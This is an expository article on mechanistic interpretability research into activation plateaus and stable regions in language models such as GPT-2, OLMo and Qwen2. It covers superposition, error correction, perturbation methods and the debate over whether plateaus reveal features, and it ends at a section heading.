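# Activation plateaus and stable regions in language models, and whether they reveal features

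## Residual streams, features and how a perturbation is measured

An activation plateau is a range of changes to a language model's internal state over which the model's output stays almost the same. Past the edge of the plateau, the output shifts abruptly. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) described the effect in the smallest GPT-2 model, and by 2026 researchers had measured it in models with seven to nine billion parameters. A stable region is a connected set of internal states that all lead to nearly the same output. A boundary is the narrow zone between two stable regions, where a small change of state changes the output a great deal.

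Research on activation plateaus is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, including which concepts they use internally and how they encode them. The field's most popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a dictionary of candidate concepts from a large sample of text, and it can be hard to tell whether an entry reflects the model or only the sample. Plateaus might offer an independent check, because researchers can push the internal state in a chosen direction and measure how far it moves before the output changes.

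### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. The models in these experiments are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, its embedding, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feedforward network that works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix converts this vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

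An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. It consists of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in the open model OLMo-7B. The individual numbers have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix connected to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The meaningful directions could therefore point anywhere, and researchers have to find them. The stream also carries the output of many more neurons than it has dimensions. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one.

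Most transformers also rescale the vector before each block takes it as input. This step, called layer normalisation, removes most of the information in the vector's length. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) therefore picture real activations, those a model produces from actual text, as lying close to the surface of a sphere.

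### Features as directions

Most of the plateau experiments start from the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is a sum of such directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, write it as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where x is the activation, dᵢ is the unit vector for feature i, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on this input, and b is a constant offset. Only the step from strengths to vector has to be linear; the strengths themselves can depend on the text in any complicated way. The familiar illustration comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen".

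Subtracting one activation from another cancels the offset:

x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σᵢ (fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)) · dᵢ

The direction from one real activation to another is a fairly broad mixture of feature directions. Heimersheim and Mendel estimate that it combines a couple of hundred features, about half with a negative sign. They used such differences as an easily computed substitute for true feature directions, which nobody can extract directly from a language model.

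Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), noted that the linear representation hypothesis, as usually stated, combines two claims. The first is that features behave linearly: two features present at once give the sum of their vectors, and a stronger feature gives a longer vector. The second is that each feature takes up a single dimension. Olah thinks the linear behaviour matters far more. The one-dimensional claim is in some doubt, since Engels and colleagues argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that some features need several dimensions. For instance, if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, a single direction describes poorly how it encodes the day. A perturbation toward "Tuesday" would then test only one of a continuous range of directions.

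### Superposition

A space of D dimensions has room for only D directions at exact right angles, but for many more at nearly right angles. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. It stored more when features were rare, using directions that were not all at right angles.

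*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for sparse autoencoders, measures how much feature directions overlap by taking each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature and averaging over all features. A value of zero means no superposition. Two random directions in D dimensions have an absolute cosine similarity of about 1/√D, which is 0.036 in GPT-2 small and 0.016 in OLMo-7B.

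These small overlaps add up. Heimersheim and Mendel use a rough estimate of 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000. Suppose each active feature has strength 1 and overlaps with some absent feature by 0.036, with random sign. The absent feature then appears to have a strength of about √100 × 0.036, or 0.36. This false signal is called interference, and theorists argue that a network computing on features in superposition needs error correction to keep it from growing layer by layer. A simple non-linearity helps. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, a unit that outputs zero below a threshold discards small amounts of noise. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) accordingly separates features that a linear decoder can recover to within a set tolerance from features that only a non-linear decoder can recover.

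### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, small network that tries to undo superposition. Its encoder takes an activation x and produces a long list of numbers, the latents, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent by a learned direction and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ(x) · dᵢ

An SAE's reconstruction x̂ follows the linear representation hypothesis, with learned directions in place of the unknown true ones. Training trades off keeping x̂ close to x against keeping few latents non-zero. The average number of non-zero latents is the SAE's L0. Plateau experiments use an SAE's direction vectors, its latents, and the reconstruction error, x̂ − x.

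*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer this way. Anthropic later trained an SAE with 13 million features on a version of its Claude model. Olah still thought it was missing at least two orders of magnitude more, because it had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods while Claude could answer questions about individual coffee shops there. Heimersheim worries instead that an SAE might contain a concept because the concept is common in the training text, whether or not the model computes with it.

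### Replacing one activation

In the basic experiment, researchers run a model on a prompt, such as "The house at the end of the street was very", an example from Janiak and colleagues. After the first layer, they replace the activation at the last token with an altered one, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the result with an undisturbed run. Interpretability researchers call this replacement activation patching. F_p(X) is the late-layer activation for prompt p when X replaces the original early activation.

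The last token is convenient because the model's next-token prediction comes from that position. It also makes prompts easy to compare. "The house at the end of the street was in" differs from the prompt above only in its final word, so the two runs have the same activations at every earlier token, and swapping one vector turns the first run into the second. Experimenters usually make the change in an early layer and measure its effect in a late one, so that it passes through as many layers as possible in between.

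Experiments differ in where they perturb the model and how much context they give it. Lee and Heimersheim perturb GPT-2 at its sixth layer, at all token positions. In some experiments in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) remove all context except a start-of-text marker, so that attention has almost no information to use and the effect of the feedforward layers is easier to see.

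### Three ways to alter an activation

The plainest method adds a multiple of a unit direction d:

x(α) = x + α · d

Lee and Heimersheim varied α from 0 to 101. For scale, two real activations at their layer are about 82 apart on average. Adding a vector usually changes the activation's length as well as its direction, which makes large perturbations harder to interpret. Finlayson and colleagues tried perturbing along straight lines but abandoned the approach for this reason. In models that normalise what each layer adds, the layers add little more than a constant to a very long activation, so the far ends of the line reveal little about the model.

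A second method, interpolation, slides from one real activation A to another, B:

x(α) = A + α · (B − A), with α from 0 to 1

Both ends are now states the model reaches on real text, but the vector halfway between them is shorter than at either end. If A and B have equal length and the angle between them is φ, the midpoint has cos(φ/2) times that length, which makes it 29 percent shorter when A and B are perpendicular. Janiak and colleagues expect most such lines to stay near the sphere of real activations, but that holds only where the angles are fairly small. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, avoid this shortening by rotating the vector from A to B along an arc while changing its length evenly from A's to B's. Interpolation also removes A at the same rate as it adds B, so a change in output may come from losing A's content as much as from gaining B's.

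The third method keeps the length fixed and only turns the vector. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, write the rotation by an angle θ toward a direction d as

x(θ) = cos θ · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ · d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, and d⊥ is d with the part along x removed. Because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the rotation doesn't change the activation's length. At 90 degrees the activation has no component along its original direction, and at 180 degrees it points the opposite way. A rotation can be a larger change than its angle suggests. For example, a turn of 40 degrees moves the activation by 68 percent of its length and reduces the component along the original direction to 77 percent of its initial size.

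Some direct evidence supports treating length and direction separately. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports experiments on Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, in which changes in direction raised the language-modelling loss up to 42.9 times as much as changes in length. Changes in length did more harm to subject-verb agreement. This pattern did not carry over to other architectures, so the experiments don't settle which of the two matters more.

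### Measuring the response

The simplest read-out is the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between the perturbed and unperturbed activations at a late layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take it at the second-to-last layer, because the last one behaves atypically. For interpolation, Janiak and colleagues define

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖₂

and plot d(α)/d(1), so that the curve ends at 1 for any pair of prompts.

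Shinkle and Heimersheim use a relative distance that takes both endpoints into account. If y is the output under perturbation, and y_A and y_B are the outputs for the two original prompts, it is

‖y − y_A‖ / (‖y − y_A‖ + ‖y − y_B‖)

which is 0 when the output matches the first prompt's and 1 when it matches the second's. A value of one half means only that y is equally far from both. It could lie midway between them, or far away from either.

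Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the next-token probabilities themselves. With P(t) for the original probability of token t and Q(t) for the perturbed one,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. Heimersheim and Mendel treat a value of 0.5 as the end of a plateau. With two possible tokens and natural logarithms, this corresponds to a large change, with the probability of the initially more likely token falling from 90 percent to roughly 42 percent. KL divergence usefully measures changes in the model's output, but its curves can look flat near zero even while the probabilities move steadily.

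For any of these read-outs, one can set a threshold and record how far the activation has to move before the read-out crosses it. For rotations, this distance is the plateau-breaking angle. A sensitive direction is one with a smaller plateau-breaking angle than usual.

### Reading a response curve

If every layer were linear, interpolating between two activations would give a straight line in both d(α)/d(1) and relative distance, so any bend comes from non-linear parts of the network. Janiak and colleagues got nearly straight curves from models with random, untrained weights. They also got them from a trained model when the two prompts were close in meaning, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", and concluded that both activations probably sit in the same stable region. That conclusion needs some care, because dividing by d(1) scales every curve to the same height and hides how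 small the total change may have been.

A curve that stays flat and then climbs steeply suggests that the later layers absorb perturbations only up to a threshold size. This plateau is typical when an experimenter pushes an activation in a direction that isn't aimed at a particular target.

Interpolating between unlike prompts, such as the two about the house, tends to give an S-shaped curve that is flat near A, steep somewhere in the middle, and flat again near B. The natural interpretation is that there are two stable regions with one boundary between them. This interpretation is safest for individual curves, because a median over a thousand prompt pairs can look smooth whether every pair changes gradually or each pair jumps at a different place.

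### Features or general robustness

The flat stretches and jumps may reflect the model's own features, or any robust network might show them. On the error-correction account, a random push changes thousands of features slightly, and later layers remove these changes as noise. A push along one feature direction concentrates the change, so a smaller push is enough to affect the output. If that is right, the length of a plateau in a given direction carries information about features.

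Lawrence Chan, commenting on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, argued that the results don't need such a specific explanation. A good model has to give the same answer to an exam question whichever worked examples precede it, even though each set of examples shifts the activation a little. Its behaviour must therefore be stable around real activations, but need not be stable around activations that never occur. Chan added that if the model uses features along particular directions, perturbations along those directions will have more effect, with or without superposition. Heimersheim conceded that the results could not show superposition, but replied that Chan had not explained how a good model achieves this stability. Some mechanism still has to shrink the perturbation as it passes through the layers.

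*Finding features in transformers* (2026) still lists this disagreement as an open problem. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might reflect learned robustness, or a tendency to pull stray activations back toward the curved surface where real ones lie. Finlayson and colleagues describe plateaus as basins that draw activations in and keep the output coherent. Research on other kinds of network also counts against treating flatness as a sign of features. Shinkle and Heimersheim cite 2018 work by Novak and colleagues, which found that neural networks are least sensitive near their training data.

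Both accounts thus predict a flat curve around a real activation, and Chan's account is also compatible with a feature direction that ends the plateau early. Distinguishing the accounts therefore depends mostly on controls: synthetic activations with the same statistics as real ones, random directions drawn as carefully as the candidate features, and blends of two candidate directions compared with each direction alone.

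## GPT-2 small in 2024: real activations resist random perturbations

Researchers began looking for activation plateaus because of a theoretical prediction. If a network computes with features in superposition, interference adds small errors at every layer, which could build up until they drown out the signal. A network that has learned to remove these errors should also remove small perturbations that an experimenter adds. Heimersheim and Mendel tested this prediction on GPT-2 small in July 2024.

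### Why computing in superposition calls for error correction

The toy networks that first demonstrated superposition only had to store features and recover them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how a network could also compute with features while they stay in superposition. They assume that each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and that few are present at once. An activation a(x) represents feature k with interference ε if some read-off vector rₖ gives nearly the right answer on every input:

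|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε

Hänni and colleagues' basic task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of features. A single neuron can do this for one pair using a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. If b₁ and b₂ are 1 when their features are present and 0 when they are absent, ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1) equals 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. But with one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need almost half a million neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, and estimate the AND of two features by averaging the neurons connected to both. Sometimes a third active feature also feeds one of those neurons and raises its output when it should be zero. When few features are active at a time, this is rare enough that the average is nearly right.

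Small errors become a problem in a deep network because each layer works on the slightly wrong outputs of the layer before. An error of 0.05 that doubled at every layer would reach 0.8 after four layers, and GPT-2 small has twelve. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, an earlier write-up of the same ideas, warned that errors would probably become unmanageable when layers are stacked, and left the problem open. The later paper solves it by alternating computing layers with error-correction layers, which makes the network twice as deep as the circuit it imitates.

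An error-correction layer first reads the strength of every feature from the incoming activation. It then writes each strength, with random signs, onto that feature's own small random set of neurons, and rounds every neuron's value to a whole number between −2 and 2. Each step of the rounding function is built from two ReLUs:

round(x) = 3 · (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

This function equals 0 up to x = 1/3, rises linearly, and equals 1 from x = 2/3 onward, so it removes any error that shifts a neuron by less than a third. The method fails if interference shifts a neuron by more than that, or if too many active features share neurons. Within those limits, Hänni and colleagues prove that a network of width d can imitate circuits with about d^1.5 features per layer. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, d^1.5 is about 21,000, although the formula omits logarithmic factors that would matter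 considerably at this size.

The rounding function has the shape of a plateau, with a flat stretch followed by a steep step. The proof shows that such a network can exist, but doesn't imply that training would find the same solution. It applies to plain stacks of fully connected layers, without attention or a residual stream. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their whole view of network computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

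### A worked example

A rough calculation shows why the direction of a perturbation should matter. Suppose a 768-dimensional space holds 20,000 features, each a unit vector in a random direction. Suppose also that later layers respond to a feature once its apparent strength passes 0.5, the midpoint of the rounding step above.

Take an activation with thirty features present at strength 1. Each overlaps with any given absent feature by about 1/√768, or 0.036, with random sign. Thirty such overlaps add up to a typical interference of

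√(30/768) ≈ 0.20

which is below the threshold.

If a push to this activation points exactly along one absent feature, that feature reaches the threshold when the push has length 0.5. A push in a random direction spreads over all 20,000 features. A typical feature receives 0.036 of the push's length, and the best-aligned one receives only about 3.9/√768, or 0.14. The random push therefore needs a length of about 0.5/0.14, or 3.6, before any feature crosses the threshold, about seven times the length needed along a single feature.

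This calculation treats the push separately from the interference already there. The typical interference is 0.20, but some features get much more. If the values follow a bell curve, about one absent feature in 175 already exceeds 0.5 before any push, or more than a hundred false alarms among 20,000 features. A network like this would work badly without a higher threshold, fewer active features, or feature directions that overlap less than random ones do, at least for features that tend to occur together.

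### Real and random starting points

Heimersheim ran the GPT-2 experiments at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with Mendel advising. He used ten-token passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and changed only the last token's activation, just before layer 1. GPT-2's layers are numbered from zero, so eleven of the twelve layers could still correct the change. He measured the KL divergence between the original and perturbed next-token probabilities, and the L2 distance and cosine similarity of late-layer activations.

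The main comparison was between runs that started from a real activation and runs that started from a random one. The random activations were drawn from a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in 768 dimensions) with the same mean and covariance as real activations. In both cases, Heimersheim moved the starting point toward another random draw from this distribution. He tried both straight lines and rotations that kept the activation's length constant.

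Under rotation, the KL divergence around real activations barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Around random activations, it started rising immediately.

Forty degrees is a large change. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, put the typical length of an activation at this layer at about 56. A rotation of 40 degrees then moves the activation by

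2 × 56 × sin 20° ≈ 38

Two real activations from unrelated texts are typically about 40 apart by their measurement and about 50 by Heimersheim's. So GPT-2 tolerates a random change to an activation almost as large as the distance between two unrelated activations.

The worked example gives nearly the same angle. Thirty nearly perpendicular unit features add up to a vector of length about √30, or 5.5, and rotating it by 41 degrees moves it sideways by 3.6, just enough to push a first feature over the threshold. The match is mostly luck, because with the 100 active features that Heimersheim and Mendel assume, the vector would have length 10 and a rotation of only 21 degrees would move it as far sideways.

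Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the comparison with straight-line pushes toward random points, 1,000 from each kind of starting point. They recorded how far each push went before the L2 distance, measured after the final layer, exceeded 20. Pushes from real activations again went further than pushes from random ones, so the effect doesn't depend on rotations or on KL divergence.

### Directions toward other real activations

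The theory also implies that a perturbation concentrated on a few features should take effect at a smaller size. Finding such directions matters because sensitivity to a perturbation comes closer than probing to testing whether the model uses a feature. A probe can detect a concept that plays no part in the computation. Hänni and colleagues prove that even a layer with random, untrained weights, if sufficiently wide, represents the AND of every pair of its input features, so a probe trained to detect one of these combinations would succeed even if no later layer used it.

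Heimersheim used the directions from one real activation to another as stand-ins for feature directions. Perturbations along these directions changed the output at smaller angles and shorter distances than perturbations toward random points. In the version by Giglemiani and colleagues, the L2 curve was steepest at an average distance of 20.6 toward real activations and 26.2 toward random ones. Both comparisons are doubtful because Lee and Heimersheim later found that the direction of this random baseline depended on the original activation.

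Even with a perfect baseline, this would be a weak test. In the worked example, a push toward another activation with thirty different features adds those thirty and removes the original thirty. The push moves along each of the sixty by 1/√60, or about 0.13, of its length, slightly less than a random push moves along its best-aligned feature. But at a length of 3.9, the push toward another activation brings all thirty new features to about the threshold, while a random push brings only about three past it. A push along a single feature would reach the threshold at a length of 0.5, so single features are a much better test.

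Heimersheim and Mendel conjectured that single features might be peaks of sensitivity, which one could find by searching for the directions that end the plateau earliest. As a first step, Heimersheim mapped the directions between one real activation and two random points, and measured the angle at which the KL divergence reached 0.5. The direction toward the real activation was the most sensitive in its neighbourhood. But the map covered only two of the many ways to vary a direction in 768 dimensions. If the direction toward a real activation is a mixture of many features, there should be many ways to make it more sensitive by shifting weight toward one of them.

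When Heimersheim fed random directions into an SAE, the number of latents each one activated ranged from 10 to 20,000, with a peak around 30. If SAE latents match the model's features, many random perturbations may be spread across far fewer features than the explanation assumes. He wasn't sure this was a valid use of the encoder, since SAEs are trained on real activations, not directions.

### How KL divergence flattens a curve

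Part of the flat stretch comes from the measure. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so zero is its minimum, and any smooth curve is level at its minimum. Suppose a push of size α changes the logit of each token t by exactly α · v(t), with no plateau of any kind. For small α,

KL ≈ (α²/2) · Var(v)

where Var(v) is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original probabilities. Halving a small push therefore cuts the KL divergence to a quarter. L2 distance has no such flat start. In a smooth network, it normally grows in proportion to the push at first.

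A model that chooses between two tokens illustrates the effect. Suppose it gives the first token a probability of 90 percent, and a perturbation lowers that token's logit at a constant rate. The KL divergence reaches 0.5, Heimersheim and Mendel's threshold, when the logit has fallen by 2.5. When the logit has fallen by half that amount, the token's probability has already dropped to 72 percent, but the KL divergence is only 0.10. On a graph, this looks like a plateau followed by a jump, even though the logit falls at a constant rate.

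Giglemiani and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2. They moved activations in a straight line right before the matrix that converts them into logits, where no later attention or MLP block could correct the change. The KL divergence still followed a step-like curve. They suspected that the steps came from the KL measure or the softmax, and based their main results on L2 distance.

The L2 curves also bend, but they begin as a sloping straight line and steepen later. For pushes toward random points, the slope first departed from its initial value by more than 10 percent at an average distance of 15, and the curve was steepest at 26, compared with 29 for KL divergence. So GPT-2 responds non-linearly to perturbations, and KL divergence makes the plateau look flatter and somewhat longer. GPT-2 seems only to dampen small errors, whereas the rounding layer of Hänni and colleagues would erase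 them completely.

KL divergence could also distort the comparison between starting points. In the two-token case, the variance in the formula is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first token. This is 0.09 when the probabilities are 90 and 10 percent, and 0.25 when they are equal. If random activations lead to less confident predictions, their KL curves would rise faster for the same change in logits, by almost three times in this example.

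The shape of KL divergence can't be the whole explanation, because the L2 measurements also show a difference between real and random. That difference disappeared when Heimersheim perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second. The shape of KL divergence can produce a step at any layer, but the difference between real and random appears only when there are enough layers between the perturbation and the output, so something in those layers responds differently to the two.

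### What the random starting point controls for

Matching the mean and covariance of real activations makes the random ones a fairer control. They lie in the same general area as real activations, have a similar length on average, and vary most in the same directions. Heimersheim also tried isotropic directions, which favour no part of the space, and GPT-2 was much less sensitive to them, so almost any candidate direction would have looked special in comparison.

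However, the normal distribution matches only the mean and covariance of real activations. Real activations might also form clusters or lie on a curved surface, and if features are sparse, each activation is a sum of a few strong features. Random draws don't reproduce this structure. Finlayson and colleagues later showed that, in models with seven to eight billion parameters, real activations are still easy to tell apart from random ones with the same mean and covariance. Heimersheim also did not match the lengths of individual activations.

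The experiment therefore shows that real activations have some property, beyond their mean and covariance, that makes the model more stable around them, but it doesn't establish whether that property is a clean set of present and absent features. The worked example doesn't predict the difference in stability. A random vector as long as the thirty-feature activation produces the same typical reading, 0.20, on every absent feature, so a random push should carry the first absent feature over the threshold equally soon from either starting point. For the theory to explain why only real activations have plateaus, interference would need to be lower in them. That may well be true, since training could arrange features that occur together to overlap less, but the 2024 experiments didn't test it.

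Heimersheim was cautious about the result for similar reasons. He wrote that it might show only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution", that is, if you give it activations unlike any that text produces.

### Robustness without superposition

Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the theory paper, objected that any good model should be stable around real activations. He also had a simple explanation for the sensitive directions. A push toward another real activation changes what the model reads off, while a random push changes it much less because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every read-off direction.

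The worked example supports Chan here. Without superposition, the 768 dimensions hold only 768 features, all at right angles to each other. The feature best aligned with a random push receives about 3.0/√768, or 0.11, of it, so the random push has to go about nine times as far as a push along a single feature. With 20,000 features in superposition, it had to go seven times as far. A large difference between random and feature directions is therefore not evidence of superposition, which makes the difference smaller in this example.

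Chan concluded that the experiments were mainly a sanity check on the method, which he hoped to see applied to SAE features. Heimersheim replied that the stability most likely arises because the intermediate layers shrink perturbations of real activations. He argued against two other explanations. A perturbation might change the probabilities without changing the top answer, but KL divergence would detect that. The final normalisation and softmax might hide the change, but then the difference between real and random activations should have remained when he perturbed the twelfth layer. He counted the shrinking as error correction in a broad sense, and granted that something as simple as neurons with thresholds might cause it.

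Heimersheim's reply makes a good case for some damping mechanism, but the inference from damping to superposition is much less secure. Hänni and colleagues call the GPT-2 plateaus "weak evidence" for error correction, which seems about right. Their theory makes a more distinctive prediction, that a network should correct errors in most directions but let signals through along its feature directions, even when it has more features than dimensions. Random perturbations can't test this prediction, and in June 2026 Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim wrote that nobody had yet tested it.

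## OLMo and Qwen2: regions that sharpen with training and size

The GPT-2 experiments measured how far an activation can move before the output changes, but not what lies past the edge of a plateau. Janiak, Heimersheim and colleagues moved from one real activation to another in models of up to seven billion parameters. The output often stayed near its starting value, jumped once, and settled near its final value. They concluded that training divides activation space into stable regions, and suggested that the regions follow meaning. Their evidence for the regions is fairly good, but their evidence about meaning is much weaker because the experiments rarely separate a prompt's meaning from its last word or from the next word the model predicts.

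### One jump or a straight line

Janiak and colleagues used OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. For each pair of prompts, they interpolated linearly between the two last-token activations after the first layer. They took the activation after the last layer as the output and plotted its relative L2 distance, d(α)/d(1), at 50 evenly spaced points.

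For the two prompts about the house at the end of the street, the top prediction is "quiet" after "was very" and "a" after "was in". In Qwen2-0.5B, the path between them gives an S-shaped curve with one sharp jump. Two other dissimilar pairs give similar curves, one ending in "he was" and "he had" and the other in "call her" and "call him".

For these pairs, Janiak and colleagues also tracked the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "a" minus the logit of "quiet" in the house example. This difference jumps along with the L2 distance, so the jump is a real change in what the model predicts. The logit difference is a useful check because, unlike KL divergence, it has no built-in flat start.

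The similar pairs gave nearly straight curves, which Janiak and colleagues took as a sign that the two members of each pair shared a region. One pair was "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Another ended in "pages of" and "pages in", and a third in "breathtaking" and "spectacular".

However, these examples come from the smallest model. In the larger Qwen2 models, the curves for similar and dissimilar pairs were more alike. Janiak and colleagues suspect that more capable models make more precise predictions, even for very similar prompts. If so, "mist" and "dust" might share a region in a small model but not in a large one.

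### Larger models and longer training

To test more than six pairs, Janiak and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from a collection of English books and recorded the steepest slope of each relative curve. A straight line has a slope of 1, and a curve with a slope of 10 could complete the change in a tenth of the path. With 50 points, a curve that never overshoots its final value can have a measured slope of at most 49.

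The median steepest slope rose with model size in both families. In OLMo, the larger model is also deeper, with 32 layers in the 7B model and 16 in the 1B, and the extra layers alone could sharpen the jump. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28 layers, so comparing them holds depth constant.

Training had a similar effect. OLMo's curves became steeper as the models processed more text, though the 1B model stopped sharpening earlier than the 7B model. The curves were nearly straight before training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the jumps. This fits the error-correction account, but it fits Chan's account equally well, because a model would also have to learn general robustness.

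Unlike the two house prompts, the unrelated passages also differ before the last token, but Janiak and colleagues replace only the last token's activation. The path therefore ends with one passage's last-token activation in the context of the other, a combination that ordinary text may never produce. The flat stretch at that end shows that the model can be stable around a real activation even when the context comes from a different passage.

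Perturbing a later layer also produces the effect. When Janiak and colleagues replaced activations after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump near the middle.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they didn't explain the exception. In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did measure plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, but they rotated activations toward chosen directions instead of interpolating between prompts, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Janiak and colleagues also don't specify which version of Gemma they tried.

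### Reading the coloured slices

The steeper slopes could mean that boundaries become narrower, or that more pairs of prompts have a boundary between them. To investigate, Janiak and colleagues mapped two-dimensional slices of OLMo-7B's activation space at several stages of training, from random weights to about 2.75 trillion tokens.

Three real activations, A, B and C, determine each slice. Every point in it has the form

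X = A + α · (B − A) + β · (C − P)

where P is the point closest to C on the line through A and B. The coordinate α measures position along that line, and β measures distance from it. Both run from −0.25 to 1.25, so the map extends somewhat beyond the three activations.

For each point X, Janiak and colleagues run the model and measure how far its output is from the output for A. They call this distance d_A and set the amount of red to

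red = 1 − d_A / (largest d_A in the slice)

They set green and blue the same way, using the distances from the outputs for B and C. A point is pure red if its output matches A's and is as far from B's and C's as any output in the slice. A patch of solid colour is therefore an area where the output hardly changes, and a sudden change of colour marks a boundary.

Before training, the colours on the maps blend smoothly into each other. As training progresses, patches of solid colour appear and the borders between them narrow. In some slices, a patch appears to split in two, which suggests that the number of regions may also grow, but Janiak and colleagues didn't count them.

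These maps are easy to overinterpret. A dark patch means only that the output is unlike all three reference outputs, so the model may make quite different predictions in two dark patches. The model also processes X in a different context for each colour, taken from prompt A for red, B for green and C for blue. If the prompts differ before the last token, the picture overlays maps of three different functions.

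### Why regions seem larger than polytopes

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) had already described a way to divide up a network's activation space. In a network built from ReLUs, each neuron is off below its threshold and on above it. A neuron in the first layer switches at a flat plane through the input space. Neurons in later layers add boundaries that can bend where they meet earlier ones. Together, these boundaries divide the space into flat-sided cells, or polytopes. Within one polytope no neuron switches, so the whole network acts as a single linear map plus a constant.

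The rounding function from the error-correction proof is a simple example. Its two ReLUs divide the number line into a flat stretch, a ramp and another flat stretch. Here, each stable region is exactly one polytope.

A language model has far more neurons, and so far more polytopes. Black and colleagues label each polytope with a spline code, which lists which neurons are on and which are off. Neighbouring polytopes differ in a single neuron, so they usually apply similar maps. They therefore suggest that a feature might be a group of nearby polytopes. When they clustered the spline codes of activations in GPT-2 small, some clusters contained words with related meanings, such as terms for groups of patients in medical trials. In an image classifier, they found that polytope boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This difference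 grew in later layers and was absent in the untrained network.

A stable region might be one of Black and colleagues' groups of polytopes, but the definitions differ. Polytopes in a group apply similar maps, which could still change the output a lot from one point to another, whereas the output in a stable region has to stay nearly constant.

To compare the sizes of stable regions and polytopes, Janiak and colleagues looked at the MLP in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, which has 4,864 gates that each scale the output of one neuron. They counted the gates with opposite signs at the two ends of a path. There were typically hundreds or thousands, although the output usually jumped only once. Qwen2's gates change smoothly, so a change of sign is only roughly equivalent to crossing a polytope boundary. The count also leaves out the model's other 23 layers and any gate that switches sign and then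 switches back, so the path probably crosses many more boundaries than they counted.

This is indirect evidence about the size of regions, as Janiak and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing the gates only at the two ends of the path doesn't show where they switch. If nearly all of them switched during the jump, the flat stretches could contain few polytope boundaries. Later measurements in GPT-2 Large did find that switches are denser in the jump. A better test would count the gates that switch between the start of the path and the start of the jump.

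Training may also enlarge the polytopes around real activations. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues followed Pythia models through training in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). They placed a small frame of points around each input and counted the neurons that switched somewhere within it. This count fell during training, while the models became more robust to small changes in the token embeddings, including those chosen to cause errors.

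They attribute this to massive activations, a few components of the activation that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and keep it far from the thresholds where neurons switch. In Pythia-160M, setting the six largest components to zero raised the count from about 2,480 to 3,260 and cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from 6.6 to 1.0 percent. Removing six random components had little effect on either number. Removing the large ones also cut accuracy from 41 to 21 percent, so part of the lost robustness may be general damage. If the explanation is right, a trained model's flat stretches may partly come from unusually large polytopes around real activations.

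### Similar meaning or the same last word

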